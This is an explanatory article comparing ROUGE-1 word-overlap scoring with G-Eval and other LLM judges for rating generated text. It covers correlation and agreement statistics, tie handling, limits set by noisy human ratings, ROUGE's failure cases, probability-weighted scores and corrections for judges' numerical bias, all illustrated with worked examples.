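# ROUGE-1 and G-Eval: word overlap versus LLM judges for scoring generated text

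## What is being scored and how a scoring method is tested

ROUGE-1 and G-Eval are methods for scoring the quality of computer-generated text, such as a summary of a news article. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the text shares with one a person wrote for the same purpose. G-Eval asks a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to rate the text against written criteria. Both exist because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

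ROUGE is almost twenty years older than G-Eval. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004), and that year the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarisation contest sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, used three of its four measures. ROUGE remained the default score in summarisation research long afterwards. G-Eval appeared in 2023, when LLM judges (language models prompted to rate or compare texts) became common.

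### Many good answers, few references

A summary is harder for a program to check than a sum because it has no single right answer. For example, "The council rejected the plan" and "Councillors voted the proposal down" report the same event but share only the word "the". Anyone scoring open-ended text therefore has to decide what to compare it with.

The text under evaluation, called the candidate, is usually compared with a reference, a text that serves as the model answer. A reference-based score such as ROUGE-1 measures how close the candidate is to the reference. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that a handful of references cannot represent all the good outputs, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended.

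References can also be poor. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues asked three experts to rate the references along with news summaries from 16 systems. On a scale of 1 to 5, the references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while summaries from BART, a neural model of the time, averaged 4.18. Many of the references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some still contained click-bait for other articles. A candidate that improves on such a reference can lose points for differing from it.

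Extra references help some metrics more than others. *References Matter* (2025) reports that BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, typically tracked human judgement less well than ROUGE when only one reference was available, but better than the word-overlap metrics when there were more.

A scorer can also work without a reference. It then reads the candidate, usually with the source document, and needs a rubric of written criteria and a scale. The SummEval rubric has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, consistency is whether the source supports every statement, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary selects the important content. To score a summary, G-Eval gives an LLM judge the article, the candidate and one such criterion.

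An LLM judge can also be reference-based. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and has it score how well the two answers match as 0, 2 or 4. A judge used this way can still recognise a paraphrase.

### Rating one text or comparing two

G-Eval uses single-output scoring, which means it rates one text at a time on a scale. ROUGE-1 also gives each candidate its own score. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two texts. The order of the texts can affect the choice, so Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave their judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Researchers can compute win rates and a ranking from many such verdicts.

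A ranking does not show whether any of the outputs is good enough to use. Scoring each output on its own can show this, but only if the judge uses the scale as people do. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable, and a judge rates the same five 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but three are usable by the worker's scores and none by the judge's.

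The problem is large in practice. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge set-ups on workplace tasks, and the share of responses rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Workers with experience in the occupation rated 61.1% acceptable. Showing the judge several responses at once, with a few scored examples, improved its ranking in all six models where they could make the comparison. But in one family of fine-tuned judges, the same change made the average scores for tasks and occupations agree less well with the workers' averages, so the best protocol for ranking responses may be the wrong one for measuring their absolute quality.

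### Measuring agreement with people

To test a scoring method, researchers collect candidate texts, have people rate them, score the same texts automatically, and calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. Most comparisons use one or more of four statistics.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The scales don't have to match, so ROUGE-1 scores between 0 and 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5.

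Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and applies Pearson correlation to the ranks. Across all pairs of texts, Kendall's tau compares the number that the metric and people rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders.

If people rank four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst and a metric swaps B and C, the metric gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation is calculated from the differences in rank, which are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and comes to 0.80. The table also shows the result if the metric gives B and C the same score. It uses tau-b, the common version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

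| Order by the metric | Spearman | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A, then B and C tied, then D | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| D, C, B, A | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The tie earns more than a guess would. A metric that ordered B and C by coin flip would average 0.83 on tau-b, and one that declines to choose gets 0.91. This matters for comparing ROUGE with LLM judges, because they tie at very different rates. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, list an average tie ratio of 0.02 for ROUGE-1 and 0.45 for GPT-4 Turbo giving a single whole-number score from 1 to 5. Averaging ten of the model's answers brought its ratio down to 0.18. (G-Eval's probability-weighted score also produces fractions.)

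Ties in the human ratings cause a different problem. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) construct a case with six texts, four of which people rate as equal. One metric also scores those four as equal and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another gives the four different scores and gets six pairs wrong. Tau-b barely separates the two metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. They propose scoring metrics by the share of pairs they get right, including correct ties, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

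Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure of how often two raters give exactly the same label, beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 summaries as acceptable and give matching labels on 86. Random labelling in those proportions would match on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this effect in real data, where judges that labelled nearly everything "safe" showed high raw agreement but little agreement beyond chance.

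Unlike correlation, kappa also detects a harsh or lenient judge. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 LLMs they tested as judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those also passed a test of whether their kappa was within or above the range of human raters.

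### Systems and single texts

All of these statistics depend on what goes into them. At the item level the question is whether a metric agrees with people about individual texts. At the system level each system's scores are first averaged over many texts, and the question is whether the averages fall in the right order. A metric can do well on systems and badly on texts, as in this invented case with two systems and three articles:

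| | System X, people | System X, metric | System Y, people | System Y, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Article 2 | 5 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Article 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.41 |

The average scores correctly rank X above Y. But on two of the three articles, the metric scores the worse summary higher, and within each system it ranks the three summaries in the reverse of the human order.

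The correct average is luck with three articles, but it need not be with more. If a metric picks the better of two summaries only 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 articles picks the better system about 97% of the time.

Real metrics show the same gap. Across 30 sets of human ratings, for tasks from summarisation to dialogue, Gao and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's average correlation with the ratings was 0.53 when comparing systems and −0.02 when comparing outputs from the same system. ROUGE-1 was therefore somewhat useful for identifying the better systems, but on average it didn't help identify a given system's better outputs.

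Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Han and Kim had five LLM judges compare answers from nine chatbots, using 4,000 pairs of answers on which a user had already voted. Two of the judges had kappas of just 0.27 and 0.30 with the individual votes, yet each ranked the nine systems with a tau of 0.89, putting 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. A third judge, GPT-6 Luna, had a tau of only 0.17. It favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, and collecting more verdicts would not correct that bias. The kappas deserve some caution because each pair had only one user's vote, and the judges could declare ties while the retained votes included none.

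Comparing systems is not always easier than comparing individual summaries. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) found that most metrics were better at comparing individual summaries when the summaries were extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the article. The difficulty of comparing systems also depends on how far apart they are. When *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs of systems with the small score differences that are common in practice, its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near 0. A correlation describes a metric on a particular set of texts, and texts are easier to rank when their quality varies widely.

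### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Human ratings are noisy. In the first round of SummEval, the experts' agreement was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles any number of raters. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which the experts rechecked disputed scores and could see each other's ratings. Some of that rise presumably came from correcting mistakes, and some may have come from conformity, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Crowd workers rated the same summaries, and the correlation between their average scores and the experts' was close to 0, so "agreement with humans" can mean quite different things depending on who the raters are.

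Noise in the ratings limits how well even a perfect metric can correlate with them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the limit. If a text's average rating is its true quality plus rater noise, the highest attainable Pearson correlation is the square root of (variance of true quality / variance of the average ratings). When each rater's noise has the same variance as true quality, one rater per text gives a limit of √(1/2), or 0.71. Three raters per text cut the noise variance to a third and raise the limit to 0.87. Cumlin checked the method on ratings of speech, films and music, but the algebra does not depend on what is being rated.

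The cap is a reason to read a correlation of 0.6 more generously, but it doesn't explain every low correlation. On one difficult group of translations, *IndicQE-APE* (2026) puts the reliability of the human scores at 0.534, which allows a correlation of up to 0.731, but the automatic systems reached only 0.234. On some rating tasks, annotators agree so closely that the cap hardly matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

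Disagreement among human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. When two people give different labels, a third rater who picks at random can hardly agree with them less than they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect on a task where five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, and an LLM judge's (Claude 3 Sonnet) agreement with their majority label was 0.72, so the judge looked as good as a person.

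Elangovan and colleagues then split the items by how much people agreed. On the most disputed items, the judge's agreement score was 0.37, compared with 0.04 for people. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, the judge scored 0.83. Human agreement on these items is 1.00 by construction, so the gap between the two scores is not informative in itself. It is more informative that the judge gave a different label from all five people on about one in nine of these items.

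Such clear items may be a minority when the texts are open-ended. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. The LLM judge matched the most common human label more often when more of the raters agreed.

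## How ROUGE-1 is computed and what its formula can miss

ROUGE-1 treats a text as a bag of words, which keeps the number of times each word occurs and discards the order. The score starts from a count of the words that the candidate and the reference share, and divides it by a length:

- Recall = shared words / words in the reference
- Precision = shared words / words in the candidate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

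F1 is high only when both recall and precision are high. It simplifies to 2 × shared words / (candidate length + reference length). All three scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

Word-overlap metrics need to limit the credit for repeated words, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues showed in *BLEU* (2002), which introduced a metric similar to ROUGE-1 for machine translation. In their example, the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the candidate is "the the the the the the the". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so a naive count gives a precision of 7/7. Clipping caps each word's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so precision falls to 2/7. ROUGE-1 also clips, taking the smaller of each word's counts in the candidate and the reference and adding them up.

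Lin's companion paper, *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004), shows that he originally defined ROUGE-1 as recall. That suited the Document Understanding Conference, where organisers fixed the length of summaries, so a system couldn't raise its score by writing more. Researchers later adopted F1 to compare systems whose outputs differ in length. Both versions are still called ROUGE-1. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) reports recall for answers about building codes, while *WILSON* (2026) reports F1 for generated pathology descriptions.

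### A worked example

The table gives F1 scores on ROUGE-1 and two of its variants for four candidates, each compared with the eight-word reference "the drug lowered blood pressure in most patients".

| Candidate | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension eased for the majority of people treated | correct | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| the drug raised blood pressure in most patients | false | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.875 |
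| the drug never lowered blood pressure in most patients | false | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| patients lowered most drug in the pressure blood | nonsense | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The correct paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/8. The sentence with "raised" shares seven of the eight reference words. Inserting "never" leaves all eight reference words in place, so recall is 1 and precision is 8/9. The scrambled sentence has exactly the same words as the reference, so it scores 1 on all three measures.

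ROUGE-1 therefore ranks the only correct candidate last. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) lists the same failures for ROUGE in general: high scores for opposite meanings and unintelligible text, and low scores for paraphrases.

These failures occur because ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight and treats a match as all or nothing. "Lowered" makes up an eighth of the reference, although the whole finding depends on it. Replacing it with "reduced" would take as much off the score as replacing it with "raised". A high score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two texts to mean the same thing, as *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) concludes from its own sentence pairs.

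ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, such as "blood pressure", instead of single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Both variants penalise the scrambled sentence heavily, but they still score the two false sentences far higher than the paraphrase because they too match only identical words.

ROUGE variants can also disagree. Lin's slides for *ROUGE* compare "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each candidate shares three single words and one word pair, "the gunman", with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give both the same score. ROUGE-L scores the first candidate higher because it has three words in the same order as the reference, while the second has two.

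ROUGE-1 can also miss a change in where a sentence appears. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) planted errors in clinical notes, one of which moved a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history. This could lead a reader to mistake a current problem for a past one, but ROUGE-1 changed by 0.000. The score did respond to random deletion, which lowered it by 0.081.

### Stemming, stop words and extra references

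A ROUGE-1 score depends on which words are counted as the same. Stemming strips word endings before the count, so "lowered" and "lowers" both become "lower". Without it, changing "lowered" to "lowers" in the example reduces the score as much as changing it to "raised". Stemming can also remove a useful difference. In Lin's police example, it turns "killed" into "kill", so both candidates get a perfect ROUGE-1 score, even though in one of them the gunman kills the police.

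Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of". Removing them prevents a candidate from earning credit for words that appear in almost any text. It also removes the blood pressure paraphrase's only match, so its score is 0. Lin tested the effect by correlating systems' average ROUGE-1 recall with human scores for how much of the reference their summaries covered. For 100-word summaries from the 2001 contest, each covering several documents, removing stop words raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.86. For ten-word summaries from 2003, it lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.90.

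Google's *ROUGE score*, a Python version of Lin's program, has optional stemming but doesn't remove stop words. Lin's program can remove them, using a list of about 600 that includes numbers and the names of days and months, which may be essential content. Two papers can therefore report different ROUGE-1 scores for the same texts even if neither used faulty software.

Synonyms need a different fix, and Lin's slides already listed matching synonyms and paraphrases as ongoing work. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) added a synonym dictionary and tried it on a short summary of phone reviews that said "screen" where the reference said "display". Counting the two as one word raised F1 from 0.571 to 0.667. A dictionary of single words would still not match "hypertension" with a phrase like "high blood pressure".

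Another remedy is to collect several references and choose a rule for combining them. Suppose the blood pressure example has a second reference, "hypertension eased in most people who took the drug". The paraphrase shares four words with it, for an F1 of 0.47. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* lets the user take either the best F1, 0.47, or the average over both references, 0.30. Lin's formula adds up the matches with all the references and divides by their total number of words, which gives a recall of 5/17, or 0.29.

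Lin's formula gives more weight to words that several references share, which is sensible when the references agree on what is important. It can also give a higher score to a candidate that strings synonyms together. Papineni and colleagues give three references, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". Against these, the clumsy "I always invariably perpetually do" has a recall of 9/9, while "I always do" has 7/9.

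### Extra words and length

ROUGE-1 doesn't use the source document, so it doesn't distinguish true additions from invented ones. Adding "within two weeks" to the reference sentence gives an F1 of 0.84, and so does adding "and cured diabetes". The source might support the first and contradict the second, but the formula counts each as three unmatched words. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that ROUGE metrics in general don't check facts against the source and provide no information about grammar or narrative flow.

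Longer candidates have an advantage on recall, since adding a word can never lower it. Precision falls with every added word that doesn't match. In the blood pressure example, a correct candidate can lose points for being either shorter or longer than the reference:

| Candidate | Length | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug lowered blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
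| the drug lowered blood pressure in most patients | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| in this large new trial the drug lowered blood pressure in most patients who took it | 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The choice between recall and F1 can reverse a ranking. Ganesan compared the short phone summary with a rambling one that included details such as the phone being a gift to the writer's girlfriend. The rambling summary scored higher on ROUGE-1 recall (0.692 versus 0.462) but lower on F1 (0.305 versus 0.571).

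F1 reduces the incentive to pad a summary but doesn't remove it. Under the simplified formula, extra text raises F1 whenever the share of its words that match is more than half the current F1. If a summary has an F1 of 0.40, adding a sentence raises the score if more than one in five of its words match. Common words like "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches.

The effect shows up in a simple baseline that uses the first few words of the source text as its headline. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) varied the number of words and found that F1 peaked at about 18, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points (out of 100) higher than with the eight words researchers usually take. Only the length had changed, so a new system that beats the usual baseline by a few points may just be writing longer headlines.

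ROUGE-1 scores for language models also vary with summary length. In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo received example summaries of a chosen length and wrote summaries of roughly that length. Its ROUGE-1 score was 70.1 with five-word examples, 75.5 with ten-word examples and 67.7 with twenty-word examples. Some of that difference may reflect quality, because a five-word summary can leave out something important.

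Summaries of different lengths can also get similar ROUGE-1 scores. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that the news summariser GSum wrote summaries about 40% longer than those of another, GLOBAL, yet had a very similar ROUGE-1 F1. Some readers would prefer the longer summaries and others the shorter ones, so the paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

### Languages other than English

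ROUGE-1 depends on splitting a text into words, and the usual software does this at spaces. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a whole clause can become one "word" that matches only an identical clause. Hebrew has spaces but attaches "and" and "the" to the next noun, so "house" and "and the house" count as two different words, and an English stemmer won't connect them. Some versions of ROUGE also discard characters outside the Latin alphabet.

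Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, collected human ratings of summaries in eight languages. For Arabic and Hebrew together, ROUGE-1 correlated at −0.25 with coherence ratings and −0.20 with completeness ratings. Using software to split words into smaller pieces before computing ROUGE-1 raised the correlations to 0.10 and 0.15. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early LLM judge, did no better, at 0.05 and 0.09.

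Mondshine and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the many forms that words take in Hebrew and Arabic. That may not be the whole explanation, because missed matches alone should pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. The figures combine both languages, and raters scored Hebrew summaries much higher for coherence than Arabic ones (3.8 against 2.6 on a four-point scale). If ROUGE-1 scores were lower for Hebrew, that alone could make the combined correlation negative. However, an earlier study that Mondshine and colleagues cite found negative correlations for ROUGE in Hebrew alone.

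Complex word forms don't always make ROUGE-1 less reliable. Turkish and Japanese build long words out of many parts, yet ROUGE-1's correlation with coherence ratings was highest for these two languages, at 0.27. Splitting words into pieces lowered it to 0.18. The Japanese ratings came from a single person, so this result is less certain than the others.

### What the formula does well

ROUGE-1 requires only counting, not a language model. Once someone has written the references, scoring another system takes almost no effort, so developers can check the effect of every change they make. In 2004, the alternative was manual evaluation, and Lin estimated that even a simple one on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference would take more than 3,000 hours of work.

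ROUGE-1 also gives the same score every time for the same texts and settings, and anyone can list the matching words to see where the score came from.

The ROUGE-1 formula uses only the words, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote them. A metric built on a language model can favour that model's own output. *SMART* (2022) tested BARTScore, which uses the BART model to score text, and found that it gave BART's own summaries −1.398, compared with an average of −2.303 for the other systems (higher is better). But every automatic metric in that study tended to give too high a rank to systems that copy sentences from the source. ROUGE-1 can still favour a system whose writing style happens to match that of the references.

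ROUGE-1 is good at detecting off-topic text. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) added off-topic content to summaries and checked whether the scores fell as the amount grew. ROUGE-1 fell every time, with a correlation of −1.0. The LLM-based metrics were erratic, and which of them passed depended heavily on the judge model. Off-topic words lower ROUGE-1's precision because they rarely match the reference. For the same reason, ROUGE-1 would also penalize useful details that the reference leaves out.

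ROUGE-1 should work best when a correct answer has to contain particular words, such as a name, a number or a technical term. Medical text often requires such words. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) had a language model rephrase medical answers in six ways and scored them again. ROUGE-1 scores changed little, probably because rephrasing keeps the names of drugs and diagnoses. Scores from the LLM judge, Prometheus, changed more than those of any other metric. The blood pressure paraphrase is a more extreme case because it replaces every important word.

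The reference should also contain little besides the required words. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra". The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1, and the same sentence with "Sydney" has a recall of 0. If the reference is the full correct sentence, the Sydney answer matches five of its six words and has a recall of 0.83.

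## How G-Eval produces a score and how scores are normalised

A G-Eval score is an average of the ratings that the judge might give, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, tested the method on summaries and chatbot replies, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. It has four steps:

1. A person writes a short task description and one criterion. For a news summary, the criterion might be coherence, with a definition and a scale from 1 to 5.
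2. The model writes a list of evaluation steps. Its prompt contains the description and the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", which it continues. This happens once, and every candidate gets the same steps.
3. A program adds the article and the candidate to the prompt and ends it with a form. The form asks for scores only, and its last line is "Coherence:", which the model completes.
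4. The program looks up the probability of each possible score and calculates the weighted average.

### What the evaluation steps do

For coherence, the model wrote three steps: identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The second step also tests relevance, since covering the main points is part of that criterion in the SummEval rubric. A well-organised summary of minor details could therefore lose coherence points, which is a good reason to read the generated steps before using them.

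The steps seem to help a little. When Liu and colleagues removed them, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with the SummEval ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.500. The largest drop was in fluency, from 0.455 to 0.403.

Liu and colleagues call the steps a "chain of thought", which is misleading because the term usually means reasoning that a model writes about a particular problem before answering it. G-Eval's steps are general instructions written before the model has seen any candidate, and the form has space only for scores, not for reasoning about the text. This is true even of the prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot reply is, where one of the steps is to give a brief explanation. Many current judges do reason about each text before scoring it, unlike the original G-Eval.

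### Weighting the possible scores

Liu and colleagues found two problems with simply using the digit the judge writes as the final score. On some tasks, one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores hardly varied. The judge also tended to give whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, so many texts received the same score.

Their solution uses information that the written digit leaves out. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. G-Eval takes the probability p(s) of each allowed score s and adds up the products:

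score = Σ p(s) × s

For example, take the paraphrase from the blood pressure example, "hypertension eased for the majority of people treated", which had a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.125. Suppose a judge rates its accuracy from 1 to 5, and compare it with a second candidate that the judge considers slightly weaker. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Candidate | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
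|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second candidate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie on that measure. The weighted score separates them because the judge assigned a higher probability to a 5 for the paraphrase.

The weighted score also hides how widely the judge's probabilities are spread. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce a score of 3, although the text in the second case may need a human check.

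Weighting makes little difference when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one digit. In *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang et al., 2025), GPT-4o mini rated companies' climate reports from 1 to 5. The weighted scores gave better results than the digits alone, but most were still close to whole numbers. Describing what each number meant also changed the distribution, moving scores away from 3 and towards 2 and 4.

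### How much weighting helps

Liu and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted scores on SummEval. The table gives their average correlations with human ratings over the four criteria:

| Judge | Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | weighted | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4 | unweighted | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5 | weighted | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| GPT-3.5 | unweighted | 0.346 | 0.317 |

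Weighting raised the Spearman correlation for both judges. The gains may be slightly larger than reported, because the scores for the four criteria in the weighted rows average 0.523 and 0.409, not the 0.514 and 0.401 that the paper gives.

The gain was much larger for GPT-3.5. Galileo's *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation*, a software vendor's guide, suggests that weighting compensates for a less capable model. However, Liu and colleagues also got the probabilities differently for the two judges. They got them directly from GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did not provide them, so they sampled 20 answers for each text and used the share of answers with each score.

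Sampling adds noise to the score. In the paraphrase example, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 20 answers has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. The difference between two texts' averages has a standard error of about 0.19, which is half the true gap between the two candidates. Halving the error would take 80 answers per text.

For GPT-4, weighting raised Spearman but lowered Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. Tau-b is higher when a judge leaves pairs tied than when it guesses their order, as in the earlier example with four summaries. It can be higher even when the judge would have ordered most of those pairs correctly. In an invented case, people rank 16 summaries without ties, which makes 120 pairs. A judge that gives whole numbers gets 64 pairs right, 16 wrong and 40 tied, so its tau-b is (64 − 16)/√(120 × 80), or 0.49.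 Weighting then breaks the 40 ties and gets 24 of them (60%) right, but tau-b falls to (88 − 32)/120, or 0.47. Breaking the ties here raises tau-b only if the judge gets more than about 63% of them right.

Liu and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare against the unweighted Kendall figures and rely on Spearman instead. That is reasonable, although Spearman also rewards a tie more than a guess. The weighted scores did better on Spearman despite this disadvantage.

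*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested weighting without relying on either statistic. It used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and checked whether the judge scored that one higher, counting a tie as half right. Across four judge models and several prompting methods, the weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

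When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, using the weighted score instead of the most likely one raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the weighted scores picked the better answer in 72% of those, so they captured real differences that the most likely scores missed. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty toward lower scores raised accuracy to 88.4%.

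Asking the judge for a brief explanation before the score reduced the benefit of weighting. For GPT-4o, the gain shrank from 4.0 to 2.3 percentage points. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the explanation lowered the accuracy of the weighted score from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities became more concentrated after the explanation, probably because the model was by then following one line of argument. These were 2024 models writing short explanations, so the result may not hold for current models that reason at length.

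In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models and also found that weighted scores usually correlated better with human ratings. The best scale was much harder to predict. They tried 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale was best for at least one. They recommend that papers report the scale and how they extracted the score, since changing either can change the result.

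### Judges' favourite numbers

Weighting can't fix the clustering problem if the probabilities are skewed towards certain digits. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced this skew to alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. They had four open models rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, before and after this training. Each score was the average of ten sampled answers, which approximates a weighted score.

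After alignment, the scores clustered around 8, even for languages where the human ratings had a very different distribution. The worst case was Gemma on English-to-German translation, where the Pearson correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. But the aligned models still correlated better in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, and all four exceptions were Gemma, so using an unaligned model as the judge is a poor solution. Of the remedies that Sato and colleagues tried, changing the score range worked best, though finding a good range took trial and error.

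Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the judge's preference for certain numbers directly by asking it for a random number. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unbiased model would give each number a probability of 0.2. All five open models they tested were biased. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, and Gemma favoured both ends of the scale. The preferences changed considerably when the request included the instructions for the rating task, so the better-performing version of their method includes those instructions.

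A number that the model overuses is weak evidence of quality, so the correction lowers its probability and raises the others. At full strength, it divides each score's probability by the probability of the same number in the random task, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the judge in the blood pressure example outputs 4 half the time when prompted for a random number, and each other number an eighth of the time. The paraphrase's probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 then become 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, and its score rises from 4.2 to 4.36.

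The next table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings for the five models. It includes an older method, contextual calibration, which measures the preference by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random-number correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of news summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
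| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

The new method did better than applying no correction on all four tasks, but it beat the older method on only two. For summaries, it helped four of the five models and roughly halved the average squared error, from 2.15 to 1.02. The gain on sentence similarity came mostly from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47.

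The number a model picks most often at random is evidently not always the score it overuses as a judge. When rating helpfulness, most of the models gave the majority of replies a 3, although the most common human rating was 4. Because the models seldom picked 3 as a random number, the correction raised its probability even further.

The strength of the correction is also difficult to set. Asato and colleagues tuned it on examples with human ratings, but when they allowed stronger corrections, the average for summaries fell to 0.314, worse than with no correction.

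### Which models still provide the probabilities

Weighting and the random-number correction both need token probabilities, which many current models don't provide. Developers usually request these as log probabilities, or "logprobs". OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that none of the company's reasoning models has provided log probabilities since o1-preview.

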